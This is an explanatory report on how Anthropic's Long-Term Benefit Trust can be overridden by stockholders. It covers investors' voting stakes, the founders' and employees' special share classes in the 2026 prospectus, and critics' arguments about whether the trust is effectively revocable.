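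The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, investigated Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic in 2024. It legally required the companies to provide information and read many of their internal documents. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google had a non-voting minority stake and no right to a board seat. Google had also lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, which are loans that can be exchanged for shares, in this case only non-voting ones. Anthropic told the CMA that, as far as it knew, no trustee had ever worked at Google.

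The CMA removed the size of Google's stake from the published decision for confidentiality, but Anthropic disclosed it in filings for an antitrust case against Google. TipRanks, relaying a New York Times report on those filings, said Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%. The filings also showed that Google had no voting rights, no board seats and no right to send an observer to board meetings.

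Amazon initially lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). A lender has no stockholder vote until it converts its notes, and Amazon's notes could become non-voting equity. Amazon may not have owned any shares when Israel spoke to Time.

By June 2026, Amazon had exchanged some of its notes for preferred stock (Fortune, 2026). Amazon did not disclose its share of the company, and outside estimates ranged from the mid to high teens in percent. An amended prospectus in November gave firmer figures, with Amazon owning 14.7% and Google 13.7% after the offering, all in non-voting stock, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Google's share just before the offering was about 12.6%.

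Even if all these shares had carried votes, Amazon and Google's combined 28.4% would have been far short of the 75% or 85% needed for an override. They could have blocked an override, but they would have needed support from many other stockholders to pass one.

Amazon could have converted the rest of its notes, which would have raised its holding from about 1.92 billion shares (14.7% of the company) to about 3.48 billion (23.8%). It chose instead to keep a contractual limit on its ownership, which was 12% according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). A 12% limit is hard to reconcile with a 14.7% stake, unless the limit is a percentage of a larger total that also counts stock options and unconverted notes.

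Converting the notes would not have given Amazon votes if the 2024 terms still applied. However, the CMA wrote only that the notes could become non-voting equity "in certain circumstances", and it removed further details from the published text, so there may have been exceptions.

A sale could also have turned non-voting shares into voting ones. Under the 2026 share structure, non-voting Class N stock generally becomes voting stock when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's registration statement. It is unclear whether the private company's non-voting preferred stock worked the same way. If it did, Amazon and Google could have sold their non-voting shares to an unaffiliated buyer who could then vote them.

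### Other investors' stakes

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, bought much of Anthropic's Series B stock. Its bankruptcy estate sold a stake of about 8% to institutional buyers in 2024, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a secondary source from Augment, a marketplace for private-company shares. Israel told Time that holders of Series B stock had no voting rights. He was describing the stock in general, which suggests that the restriction passed to the buyers of FTX's stake, but he did not say whether a sale could restore the votes.

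Microsoft's and Nvidia's stakes before the offering are less clear. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* lists Google's parent company and Amazon as the only significant holders disclosed in the prospectus. Anthropic did not have to name investors with less than 5% of its shares unless they were selling some in the offering, so any stake Microsoft or Nvidia already had was probably below 5%. Both bought non-voting stock alongside the offering, but they may have held voting stock before.

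The main venture investors also held fairly small stakes. Asianet Newsable collected press reports that valued ICONIQ Capital's stake at $17 billion, Menlo Ventures' at $14 billion and Spark Capital's at $7 billion. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, these stakes would be about 1.8%, 1.5% and 0.7% of the company. The percentages would be lower if the reported values were based on a later, higher share price.

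Some venture firms must have had votes, since holders of voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi to the board. The number of votes each firm had is unknown. A firm with 2% of the equity would have had little effect on a combined vote of all the voting stock, but it could have mattered more in the separate votes. In those, the certificate counts most voting preferred stock as its own group. From November 2025, anyone with more than a quarter of that group's votes could block the separate votes.

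### A worked vote count

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose Anthropic had 100 shares, of which 35 had no vote and 65 had one vote each. An override requiring 85% of the votes would need 55.25 shares, so holders of more than 9.75 voting shares could block it.

Non-voting stock therefore lowers the share of the company's total equity needed for an override, in this case from 85% to 55.25%, although its holders can't vote for one. At the 75% threshold that applied before November 2025, supporters would have needed 48.75% of the equity.

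Whether non-voting stock protects the trustees depends on how its holders would have voted.

| The 35 shares | Total votes | Votes needed for 85% | Votes needed from the other 65 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry no votes | 65 | 55.25 | 55.25 |
| Carry votes, and their holders support the override | 100 | 85 | 50 |
| Carry votes, and their holders oppose the override | 100 | 85 | 85, which is impossible |

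Amazon and Google's lack of votes would make overriding the trustees slightly harder if the two companies supported an override, because other stockholders would have to supply about five more shares. It would make an override much easier if they opposed it, because they could have blocked it with their votes.

Critics mostly had the first case in mind, since Amazon and Google both profit when Anthropic does. But they also sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's, and they are rivals in cloud computing. They might not have agreed on what should replace the trust, and they might not have wanted to give Anthropic's other investors more power.

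### The founders' blocking minority

The seven founders owned roughly equal shares of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Dario Amodei's at about 2%, so the seven together owned about 14%. The prospectus gives similar figures. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each founder as of 30 September 2026, or about 1.7 billion in total. The total includes some stock options, which carry no vote until their owner uses them to buy shares.

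A 14% stake is slightly too small to block a vote that needs 85% of all the equity. But the founders held a larger share of the votes than of the equity, because other holders had non-voting stock. The table below assumes that every voting share, including the founders', carried one vote.

| Equity without votes | Founders' share of the votes | Can they block at 75%? | Can they block at 85%? |
|---|---|---|---|
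| None | 14% | No | No |
| 14%, about Google's stake | 16.3% | No | Yes |
| 28%, about Amazon's and Google's stakes | 19.4% | No | Yes |
| 35%, as in the example above | 21.5% | No | Yes |

On these figures, Google's non-voting stake alone was enough to give the founders a blocking minority in the combined vote from November 2025. The founders could also block the separate votes, one of which belongs to them. Outside investors therefore probably could not have used the override against united founders, even with the support of all other voting stockholders.

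Since November 2025, any two founders have had enough stock to block the separate votes, because each has about a seventh of the founders' total. The combined vote is harder to block. In the example with 65 votes, five founders with two shares each would have 10 votes, just above the 9.75 needed.

It is less certain that the founders could block the combined vote before November 2025. Blocking it then took more than a quarter of the votes, and a group with 14% of the equity would have had that many only if more than 44% of the equity had no votes. But the founders probably owned more of the company in 2024 than in 2026, because the company had sold new shares to fewer investors by 2024, so they may have had a blocking minority all along.

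Employees with voting common stock could have helped the founders block the combined vote. In the example, founders with 14 shares would have needed just over 2.25 more from employees or other allies to block at the 75% threshold. How much voting stock employees owned is unknown. Many technology companies pay staff partly in options, so employees' economic interest may have been much larger than their vote.

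A blocking minority protects the trustees only if its members want to. At the offering price of $83, each founder's shares and options were worth about $20 billion before the cost of exercising the options, so the founders had financial reasons to oppose cautious trustees. Two of them also sat on the board that the trust is meant to influence. If the founders joined an override in the example, they would supply 14 of the 55.25 votes needed, and the other 41.25 would have to come from the remaining 51 voting shares. The trustees would then depend on employees or outside investors to block the override.

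### Later funding rounds

Issuing new shares can dilute a blocking minority only if the shares carry votes. In the example, selling 30 new voting shares to other people would cut the founders' share of the votes from 21.5% to 14.7%, too little to block a decision that needs 85%.

The number of shares an investor gets also depends on the price. Infobae reported that Amazon's and Google's notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. At $2.09, a billion dollars in notes converts into about 478 million shares, nearly as many as two founders own together. At the 2026 offering price, a billion dollars bought 12 million shares.

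Early investments therefore threatened the founders' voting power most, but much of that money bought stock without votes. The later venture rounds had less effect despite their size. Altimeter, Dragoneer and Greenoaks each invested $2 billion in May 2026, which would have bought each of them about 0.2% of a company worth $965 billion.

Anthropic hasn't published how many votes it sold in each round, so the exact change in the founders' share can't be calculated. The known terms suggest that the company could raise a lot of money without giving outside investors enough votes to overrule the founders.

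### Influence without votes

Amazon and Google are also Anthropic's suppliers. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that they rent Anthropic the computing power to train and run its models, resell those models to their own customers and offer competing models. A supplier can put pressure on a company's management without a stockholder vote, for instance by delaying new capacity or asking for better terms.

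The CMA asked whether Google had gained "material influence" over Anthropic's commercial policy through its investments, its supply of computing power or its other rights. Material influence is the lowest level of control under UK merger law, and a company can have it without owning a majority of the other company's votes.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in November 2024 that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. Google could consult Anthropic's management on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic also bought computing power from Google and Amazon and sold its models through several channels. Internal documents showed a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, most of it technical. The East Anglian Daily Times reported that Anthropic welcomed the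 decision and described itself as "an independent company".

The CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic, but it did not reach a conclusion on whether Amazon did. It ended the Amazon case in September 2024 because Anthropic's UK revenue did not exceed £70 million and the two companies did not together supply 25% of any relevant UK market.

Amazon had reason to expect more influence than Google. It was Anthropic's primary cloud provider, and the CMA noted that a supply agreement can create material influence if a developer becomes dependent on it. Amazon could also raise concerns with Anthropic about significant business issues. According to the CMA's summary of the case, Amazon had a right to hear first about any attempt to take control of Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. That right gave Amazon a formal role in a possible sale of the company, but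 it would not help Amazon change the trust.

Both decisions describe Anthropic as it was in 2024, and its dependence on suppliers has probably grown since then. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the company had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power. That is about 13 times its annual revenue, if every quarter matched the third quarter's $17 billion. The total covers all suppliers, not just Amazon and Google, but a company with such large commitments has less freedom to give up revenue or fall out with its suppliers.

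Amodei told Time in 2024 that Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic were "worlds apart" from Microsoft's deal with OpenAI, which entitled Microsoft to 49% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion investment. The gap in scale has since narrowed. According to Infobae, Amazon invested another $5 billion in 2026 and committed up to $20 billion more, and Google committed up to another $30 billion.

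Daniel Colson, who leads the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told Time he expected that if Anthropic ran short of money, its directors would ask whether their duty to stockholders required them to accept a large technology company's terms. Directors chosen by the trust would face the same question, because they owe duties to stockholders too.

An investor with this kind of influence might never need the override. Suppose the trust's directors wanted to delay a model, and Amazon warned that it would give new computing capacity to other customers unless Anthropic released it on time. The directors could give way to protect the company, even though the trust would keep all its formal powers. Carrying out the threat would cost Amazon sales and reduce the value of its stake, so the threat would be most credible in a dispute that Amazon considered worth that loss.

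## Who can override the trust under the share structure in the 2026 prospectus?

The founders and employees can probably override the trust if they act together. That is how thezvi reads the registration statement, and other accounts of Anthropic's new share classes fit his reading. The exact rule is unclear, including what share of each group must agree and whether the trustees or directors have any say.

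The public offering replaced the classes of stock used in the earlier thresholds. The new classes do not include investors' preferred stock. The seven founders control a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, but that share does not seem to be enough to change the trust.

### The status of the offering

The offering closed on 20 November 2026, so the structure is now in place. On the first day of trading, The Tech Portal reported that the founders already held their special share and the trust held its own.

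Anthropic described the share structure in a draft that Reuters saw in September, a public registration statement filed on 26 October and amended on 2 November, and a final prospectus. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) cites the final prospectus for Anthropic's estimate that it would keep about $117 billion from the offering and the private sale after fees.

The main terms of the founders' control were the same in the draft and final prospectus. Under the draft, seven founders decide by majority how to direct 50.1% of the vote, according to the Reuters report that The Straits Times carried as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Libnanews reports the same terms from the final prospectus and gives more detail on how they end.

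The seven founders each sold about 1.4% of their holding in the offering, and their special share kept its full vote. Financial Express reports that each founder sold 3,378,378 shares, or about 23.65 million in total. Existing stockholders sold the same total, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026), so the founders were apparently the only existing stockholders who sold.

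### The five classes of stock

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock. Only Class A and Class N carry a financial stake in the company.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote while Class F exists | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
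| E | Employees other than the founders | On limited matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote while the share exists | None |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes most of the directors, generally with no other vote | None |

The general vote covers most matters that stockholders decide, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose.

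Class N stock becomes Class A stock if its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so the number of voting shares can grow even if Anthropic issues no new ones. The private sale alongside the offering added 313.25 million Class N shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic can't vote the fund's shares because they are Class N.

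### What the founders' 50.1% covers

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Its weight adjusts so that it always makes up 50.1% of the general vote. If all the Class A shares together have V votes, the Class F share has:

V × 50.1 / 49.9, or about 1.004V

With 7.5 billion Class A shares, roughly the number after the offering, the Class F share would have about 7.53 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share's votes would rise to about 8.53 billion. New voting shares therefore cannot dilute the Class F share's part of the general vote, whereas they could dilute the founders' blocking minority under the old certificate.

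Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they generally could not change the outcome of a stockholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

However, a change to the trust may not count as a general matter. Libnanews reports that the Class T arrangements have their own conditions for amendment. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the trust's and the founders' powers together as if they were percentages of the same vote. The founders' majority lets them pass ordinary resolutions and elect three of the seven directors, but neither power allows them to rewrite the trustees' rules.

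Under Delaware law, the Class F share could alone supply the usual stockholder majority for amending the certificate. But an amendment also needs a board resolution and, if it would harm Class T stock, a separate vote of that class.

### How much stock the founders own

The founders also each own about 240 million shares of Class A stock. Reports of their combined stake vary widely because they give the same 1.68 billion shares as a percentage of different totals.

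| Total used for comparison | The seven founders' combined share |
|---|---|
| Class A stock | About 22% |
| General vote, from their Class A stock alone | About 11% |
| General vote, including the Class F share | About 61% |
| All outstanding shares | About 13% |
| All shares, including those that options and notes could create | About 9% |

The 22% is the seven founders' combined share of Class A stock after the offering, at 3.2% each, not their share of the whole company. The last two rows use The Tech Portal's market values at the offering price, which are $1.1 trillion for outstanding shares and about $1.5 trillion with potential shares included. Each founder's holding includes about 2.8 million options and stock units, too few to change these results much.

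Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. That would leave each with about 48 million shares, and together they would hold 4.5% of today's Class A stock. The Class F share would still have 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg writes that a founder can keep a say over the Class F share even after giving away 98% of their shares.

Dario Amodei also keeps the votes on some shares he has given away. His disclosed holding includes about 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving. The funds cannot withdraw his permission to vote them.

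### How Founder LLC votes

The members of Founder LLC are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei and their co-founders Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Tom Brown. Each has one vote, however much Anthropic stock they own. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, is not a member.

Any four of the seven founders can normally decide how the Class F share votes. On a general matter, those four can outvote everyone else, including the other three founders. Those three could vote their personal Class A shares the other way, but even if every other Class A stockholder joined them, they would have 49.9% of the vote.

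Some decisions within Founder LLC need more than a simple majority, according to Libnanews. It is unclear whether overriding the trust is one of them, though it would be an obvious candidate. If an override needed the support of five founders, three could block it, which they could not do under simple majority rule.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. A tie can't happen when all seven founders vote yes or no, but if one abstains or leaves, the other six might split three to three.

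Suppose the founders deadlock on a general matter, and Class A stockholders cast 70% of their votes in favour and 30% against. The Class F share's 50.1 percentage points are then split in the same proportion, with about 35.1 in favour and 15.0 against. The Class A shares add about 34.9 and 15.0, for a total of 70 to 30. A deadlock among the founders therefore gives the decision to the Class A stockholders, who include the founders.

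This rule also requires a quorum, so if there is a deadlock and too few votes take part, the Class F share might be left without instructions.

If the founders deadlock over an override and the usual rule applies, public investors could supply the approval that the founders could not agree to give. If the rule doesn't apply, the deadlock would count as a refusal and protect the trustees. The founders have not split publicly, so there is no public example of how they would handle a split. Reuters noted that the group was still united more than five years after its members left OpenAI.

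### How employees get Class E votes

Class E stock gives employees other than the seven founders a vote on certain matters, separate from the votes of any Class A shares they own. Popular AI describes the stock's purpose as voting on "specified protections", and NDTV Profit refers to "limited matters".

According to thezvi, Anthropic allots Class E votes among employees almost entirely in proportion to the number of shares each has pledged to charity.

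Suppose one employee has pledged 600,000 shares, a second 300,000 and a third 100,000, while 50 others have pledged none. The first employee would have about 60% of the votes and could win any majority vote alone. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in autumn 2026, but a few early employees with large pledges could hold most of the Class E votes.

Anthropic may have chosen this formula because people who are giving their shares away gain less personally when the company's value rises, so they might judge a dispute with the trust more on the merits than other stockholders would. But they aren't entirely disinterested, because a higher share price lets them give more to causes they care about, and they work for a company whose chief executive and president are both founders.

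It is unclear whether employees keep their Class E votes when they leave. If they don't, management can affect who votes by choosing whom to dismiss. A dispute over safety might also lead the employees most worried about it to resign, and they would then have no vote on an override.

### Can founders and employees override the trust together?

thezvi's claim that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees" is an interpretation of the registration statement.

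The rest of the structure supports him in three ways:

- Class E stock has no economic rights and no general vote, so Anthropic must have created it for some special decision. A change to the trust is a likely one.
- The founders would not need the employees if the Class F share alone could change the trust.
- thezvi reports that Class E stock ends when the Class F share does, which would make sense if the two classes hold a power jointly.

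He could still be wrong. Since Class E votes follow charitable pledges, the "specified protections" might concern employees' donations instead of the trust. Even if an override does need employees' approval, it might need other approvals too.

The details that would settle the matter should be in the agreements on the trust and the founders that Anthropic filed with its registration statement, and in the new certificate. Several points remain unknown:

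- the share of Class E and Class F votes that an override requires
- whether Class A stockholders vote on it too
- whether the trustees or the board must consent
- whether the same vote can end the trust as well as amend its powers.

Who can override the trust depends mostly on whether an override needs a board resolution. The trust's four directors could refuse to pass one, so thezvi's reading is right only if the founders and employees can act without the board, or if enough of those directors agree with them.

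The table below compares thezvi's reading with two other ways Anthropic could have written the rule, to show how much the founders' position depends on his being right. The 75% and 85% thresholds come from the old certificate, and there is no evidence that Anthropic kept them.

| How the rule might count votes | Could the founders block an override? | What else would they need to pass one? |
|---|---|---|
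| Separate approval by Class F and Class E | Yes | Enough Class E votes |
| 75% of the general vote | Yes | About 35% of the Class A stock they don't own |
| 85% of the general vote | Yes | About 61% of the Class A stock they don't own |
| 75% of Class A stock alone | No, with 22% | About 68% of the Class A stock they don't own |
| 85% of Class A stock alone | Yes, with 22% | About 81% of the Class A stock they don't own |

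In four of the five versions, nobody can override the trust without the support of at least some founders. The exception leaves out the Class F share and uses the lower threshold. In the last version, the founders would also lose their veto once they had given away most of their shares, because 4.5% of Class A stock is too little to block an 85% vote.

The founders control about 61% of the general vote, but they can't pass an override in any of these versions without votes from employees or other stockholders.

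### If founders and employees agree

Suppose the trust's four directors refuse to release a model, and the trustees support them. Five founders want to replace the trustees, and so do employees with most of the Class E votes.

On thezvi's reading, the founders first direct that the Class F share be voted for the change, and the employees then approve it with their Class E stock. The change takes effect even if most Class A stockholders oppose it, as long as the rule gives them no vote. New trustees could then use the Class T share to replace the directors.

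In October 2026, the trustees who could be overruled were Neil Buddy Shah, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty.

Under the old certificate's thresholds, the founders would have needed different allies, either preferred stockholders in the separate votes, where employees' stock did not count, or supporters with enough stock to reach 85% of the combined vote.

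The number of founders needed also seems to have fallen. The old separate votes required 75% of the founders' stock, which meant six founders with roughly equal holdings. Founder LLC needs only four founders for an ordinary decision. The five founders in this example would therefore have failed under the old rules but could succeed now, unless Founder LLC requires more for a change to the trust.

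### If founders and employees disagree

On thezvi's reading, all seven founders together can't override the trust if the employees refuse. The founders have a majority of the general vote, but the employees must also approve in a separate vote. Under the old thresholds, the founders could have overridden the trust without the employees if enough preferred stockholders agreed.

An override also fails if the employees want it and the founders refuse. This result has changed less, because the founders already had a separate vote and probably enough stock to block the combined vote.

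The new structure would therefore give employees a new veto and remove the one private investors had. A fund that bought every Class A share the founders don't own would have most of the Class A votes, but it could not start or stop an override.

Even without employees' support, the founders would have some influence over the trust's fourth board seat through Daniela Amodei's place on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires an independent nominating committee, but according to the Reuters report KSL carried, Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board.

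### When the founders' share ends

Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share goes away once Founder LLC has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Libnanews, working from the final prospectus, adds that the 90 days must be consecutive and that a further period of 450 days follows. Anthropic then takes back the share without paying for it, about 18 months after the process began. Other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

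The 450-day wait could concentrate the founders' power. If the Class F share keeps its vote during that period and the normal majority rule still applies, two remaining founders would have to agree on how to cast that vote, while a single remaining founder could direct 50.1% of the general vote alone. The Founder LLC agreement may prevent this, since it would be odd to trust two founders with a power designed for seven.

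The process can't begin until five founders have left, so it may be many years away. thezvi expects the share to last well past when Anthropic anticipates a "singularity", the point at which AI progress transforms the world beyond prediction. If he is right, the founders and employees will hold the override during the years when Anthropic expects to make its most important decisions.

Once the Class F share ends, Class A stockholders decide general matters and elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board also divides into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so a new majority of Class A stockholders would need more than one election to replace all the directors it can elect.

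It is unclear who could override the trust at that point. Both groups in thezvi's reading would have lost their special stock. thezvi thinks the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders leave, which suggests an override would then be impossible or very difficult. But the rules might instead give that power to Class A stockholders.

A high threshold would be hard to meet in a public company, which has many small stockholders who never vote. A private company with a few dozen large investors can ask each of them for approval. If an override required 85% of all Class A votes and holders of 80% of the stock took part, it would fail even if they all supported it.

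The number of voting shares might also have grown by then, if Amazon, Google or the Public Benefit Fund had sold Class N stock.

| Situation | Result on thezvi's reading | Result under the old thresholds from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and employees agree | They can override the trust | They also need preferred stockholders, or 85% of the combined vote |
| Founders agree, employees refuse | The override fails | It can pass with enough preferred stock |
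| Employees agree, founders refuse | The override fails | It probably fails |
| The founders' share has ended | Unclear, since Class E ends too | The old rules did not include a Class F share |

The last column assumes that the trust agreement used the certificate's thresholds, which is likely but unconfirmed.

### If the Class T stock ceases to exist

Class T stock has no expiry date, and the trust keeps its right to appoint directors if the founders' share ends first. Anthropic still planned for the possible end of the Class T stock, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL's Reuters report gives this purpose but not what would trigger the change.

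The September 2026 certificate suggests one way this could happen, since it allowed the trust to agree to convert its stock into ordinary shares. A stockholder override might be another, if the override power covers ending the trust as well as changing it.

The other stockholders would then presumably elect directors to the board seats that the trust now fills. Who benefited would depend on whether the founders' share still existed.

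| | Class F share exists | Class F share has ended |
|---|---|---|
| Class T stock exists | The trust elects most directors, and the founders control the election of the rest | The trust elects most directors, and Class A stockholders elect the rest |
| Class T stock has ended | The founders would probably control the election of the whole board | Class A stockholders would probably elect the whole board |

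The founders would therefore gain the most from ending the trust while they still hold the Class F share. They would go from controlling three board seats to all seven without buying any stock. If thezvi's reading is right and covers this step, employees with Class E stock would have to approve it, which would give the founders control of the board that employs both groups.

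## Does the override make the trust revocable?

Critics of the override argue that trustees will not use their powers against stockholders who can take those powers away at any time. The trust is probably not "revocable" in the strict legal sense, because the stockholders who can change it did not create it. But the critics' practical worry doesn't depend on that term, and it combines three claims. There is good evidence for the first, that stockholders can lawfully end the trust. The second, that they are likely to do so, looks doubtful. Nobody outside the company can yet confirm or rule out the third, that the possibility already restrains the trustees.

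### The critics' argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A large enough group of stockholders can rewrite the trust agreement without the trustees' consent.
2. Rewriting it can include removing the trustees' powers.
3. The trustees know this.
4. The trustees will therefore not use their powers against the stockholders' wishes.

Anthropic and its lawyers have confirmed the first premise, and Anthropic's statement that stockholders can change "the Trust and its powers" supports the second. The third is hard to doubt because the trustees work under the agreement. But the conclusion also depends on two assumptions. Stockholders who dislike a decision must be able and willing to gather the votes, and the trustees must be people who would rather give in than lose their powers. Most of the disagreement is about these assumptions.

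Zach Stein-Perlman published the best-known version in May 2024, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. His claim was more cautious than the title suggests. He wrote that the public information was consistent with a trust "quite subordinate to stockholders", and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. He also argued that the threat of an override could restrain the trustees even if nobody ever used it. He did not want the trust to have as much power as possible, and accepted that someone might need to intervene if it collapsed or acted illegitimately.

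Stein-Perlman also argued that Anthropic knew what the public needed to judge the trust and could easily have published a percentage in place of the word "supermajority". The best explanation he could find for the secrecy was that the terms were weak and would embarrass the company. He suggested that Anthropic could at least let an auditor read the agreement and publish an opinion.

Companies often keep agreements with investors private out of habit or because the investors want it, so withholding the whole agreement is weak evidence, though withholding a single number is harder to explain. But when Stein-Perlman obtained the certificate of incorporation in June 2024, the numbers in it did not support his suspicion. Anthropic later filed agreements on the trust with its registration statement, so the argument from secrecy is now mainly of historical interest.

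### What Stein-Perlman changed his mind about

After reading the certificate, Stein-Perlman wrote in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that his concerns "all still stand in some form". He found nothing bad in the certificate and counted that as a small point in Anthropic's favour. He expected most of the stockholders' power over the trust to come from the trust agreement, which he still couldn't read.

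His later comments were milder. An independent person told him that the stockholders' right to enforce the trust was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. He welcomed this but had not verified it. He also couldn't work out from public information who held Anthropic's voting shares, partly because only some Series C shares carried votes, but what he learned while trying led him to tentatively call the certificate's voting threshold "super reasonable".

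By then he still wanted two things from Anthropic: that it promptly announce major changes to the trust, and that it either publish the trust agreement or let an outsider he trusted read it in confidence and report any serious concerns. He said neither was a high priority for him and that he was annoyed at Anthropic for boasting about a trust it had not shown to be effective. He had gone from suspecting that the trust was powerless to saying that Anthropic had not proved otherwise.

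Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, gave the closest thing to a direct reply from its staff when he told Time that Amazon and Google could not vote on the trust's rules. Stein-Perlman responded by asking who did own the voting shares and how that could change. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, its rules for managing the risks of new models, gave the trust enough oversight to identify breaches. Stein-Perlman answered that this was good but did not affect his argument, because stockholders might still be able to overrule the trust.

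### Later critics

Mikhail Samin, a critic of the company who writes on the same forums, argued more broadly that Anthropic's governance, including the trust and the board, is weak, opaque and open to investors' influence. He wanted a structure that would work even if the company's leaders proved untrustworthy. Much of his evidence concerns what those leaders told early investors and staff about staying behind the frontier of AI capabilities. It is relevant to whether the leaders need an independent check, but it helps little in determining how many votes can remove that check.

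Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and doctoral candidate Idan Reiter accept most of the critics' premises and approve of the result. Interviewed about their paper for *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried said he expected trustees to "back off" if investors strongly opposed their plans, because they would not want to lose their positions. He thinks this restraint makes the structure workable.

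But Fried did not think the trust was powerless. He expected the trustees to push the company in a certain direction without going too far. He also said that needing agreement from the trust or its directors could slow Anthropic down in a fast-moving business. A trust that always gave in would not cause such delays, so Fried's account supports a weaker conclusion than the critics': the override limits how far the trustees can go but leaves them some influence.

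### Is the trust legally revocable?

The settlor of a trust is the person who creates it and puts property into it. A trust is revocable if the settlor keeps the power to end it and take the property back without the trustees' consent. While the settlor of a revocable trust is alive, the law treats the property in many ways as still theirs, and their creditors can usually reach it. The settlor of an irrevocable trust gives up the power to take the property back, so other people can rely on the arrangement.

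Anthropic is the closest thing its trust has to a settlor, because the company set up the trust and issued the Class T stock. The 2023 terms gave the override to the stockholders and did not let the company end the trust alone. Under the certificate's thresholds, no single investor had enough votes to use the override. The stockholders would not have got any valuable property back by using it, since Class T stock has no meaningful economic value.

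A trust protector is a closer comparison. This is someone, other than the settlor or trustees, who is authorised by the trust agreement to replace trustees or change the terms. A settlor can give up the power to revoke a trust and still name a protector with wide powers. Lawyers would call that trust irrevocable, but its trustees would not be independent of the protector. Anthropic's trustees are likewise not independent of whoever can assemble the votes for an override.

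The override is harder to use when votes are spread among many holders. A single settlor can revoke a trust on impulse, but stockholders seeking a supermajority need a proposal that dozens of holders will support, some of whom may not want to get involved. One forum commenter wanted to strengthen this protection by counting votes according to the square root of each holder's shares, so that a holder with 10,000 shares would have 100 votes, only ten times as many as a holder with 100 shares. The commenter saw that a large investor could get around the rule by splitting its stake among many shell companies, and suggested that shares might lose their votes when their original owner transferred them.

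Gioino reports that Fried and Reiter believe the override lets stockholders remove the trust's directors as well as end the trust. This broader reading would matter mainly for speed, because stockholders could change control of the board without first installing new trustees. Morley and colleagues, who helped draft the agreement, mentioned only a power to amend it, and their account is the better evidence of the original terms.

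### How likely is an override?

An override looks unlikely in most disputes. The founders could probably block one under the old thresholds, and on thezvi's reading of the 2026 rules, an override needs support from both the founders and the employees. Outside investors would therefore have to persuade people who have said for years that the trust is part of Anthropic's mission.

A public fight would also hurt stockholders. Anthropic presents the trust to customers, regulators and job applicants as evidence that it takes safety seriously, and an override would make that evidence much less convincing. The trustees could publicly explain what they had tried to stop. If the dispute was about a dangerous model, this might draw regulators' attention or lead employees to resign, and stockholders could lose more than they would have lost from the trustees' decision.

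The investors also knew about the trust when they bought their shares. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit, according to NDTV Profit. Someone who bought at a price that reflected this risk has less reason to support an override over one delayed product than over a long pause that threatens the company's survival.

One participant in the 2024 forum discussion drew the opposite conclusion from the investors' behaviour, arguing that Amazon and Google must have had more power than the trust or the employees, because they would not have invested billions in a company that could decide to pause for months or years. Others replied that the investors may have thought a pause was unlikely, or that the possible profit justified the risk. An investment with a 20% chance of becoming worthless because of a pause and an 80%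 chance of tripling, for example, has an expected value of 0.8 × 3, or 2.4 times the money invested. An investor could accept those odds without any power to prevent the pause.

### Can the threat alone restrain the trustees?

The override could do harm even if stockholders rarely or never used it, because the trustees might avoid every decision that could provoke its use. But the threat would deter them only if they believed that a particular group of stockholders could gather enough votes and would accept the consequences of a conflict.

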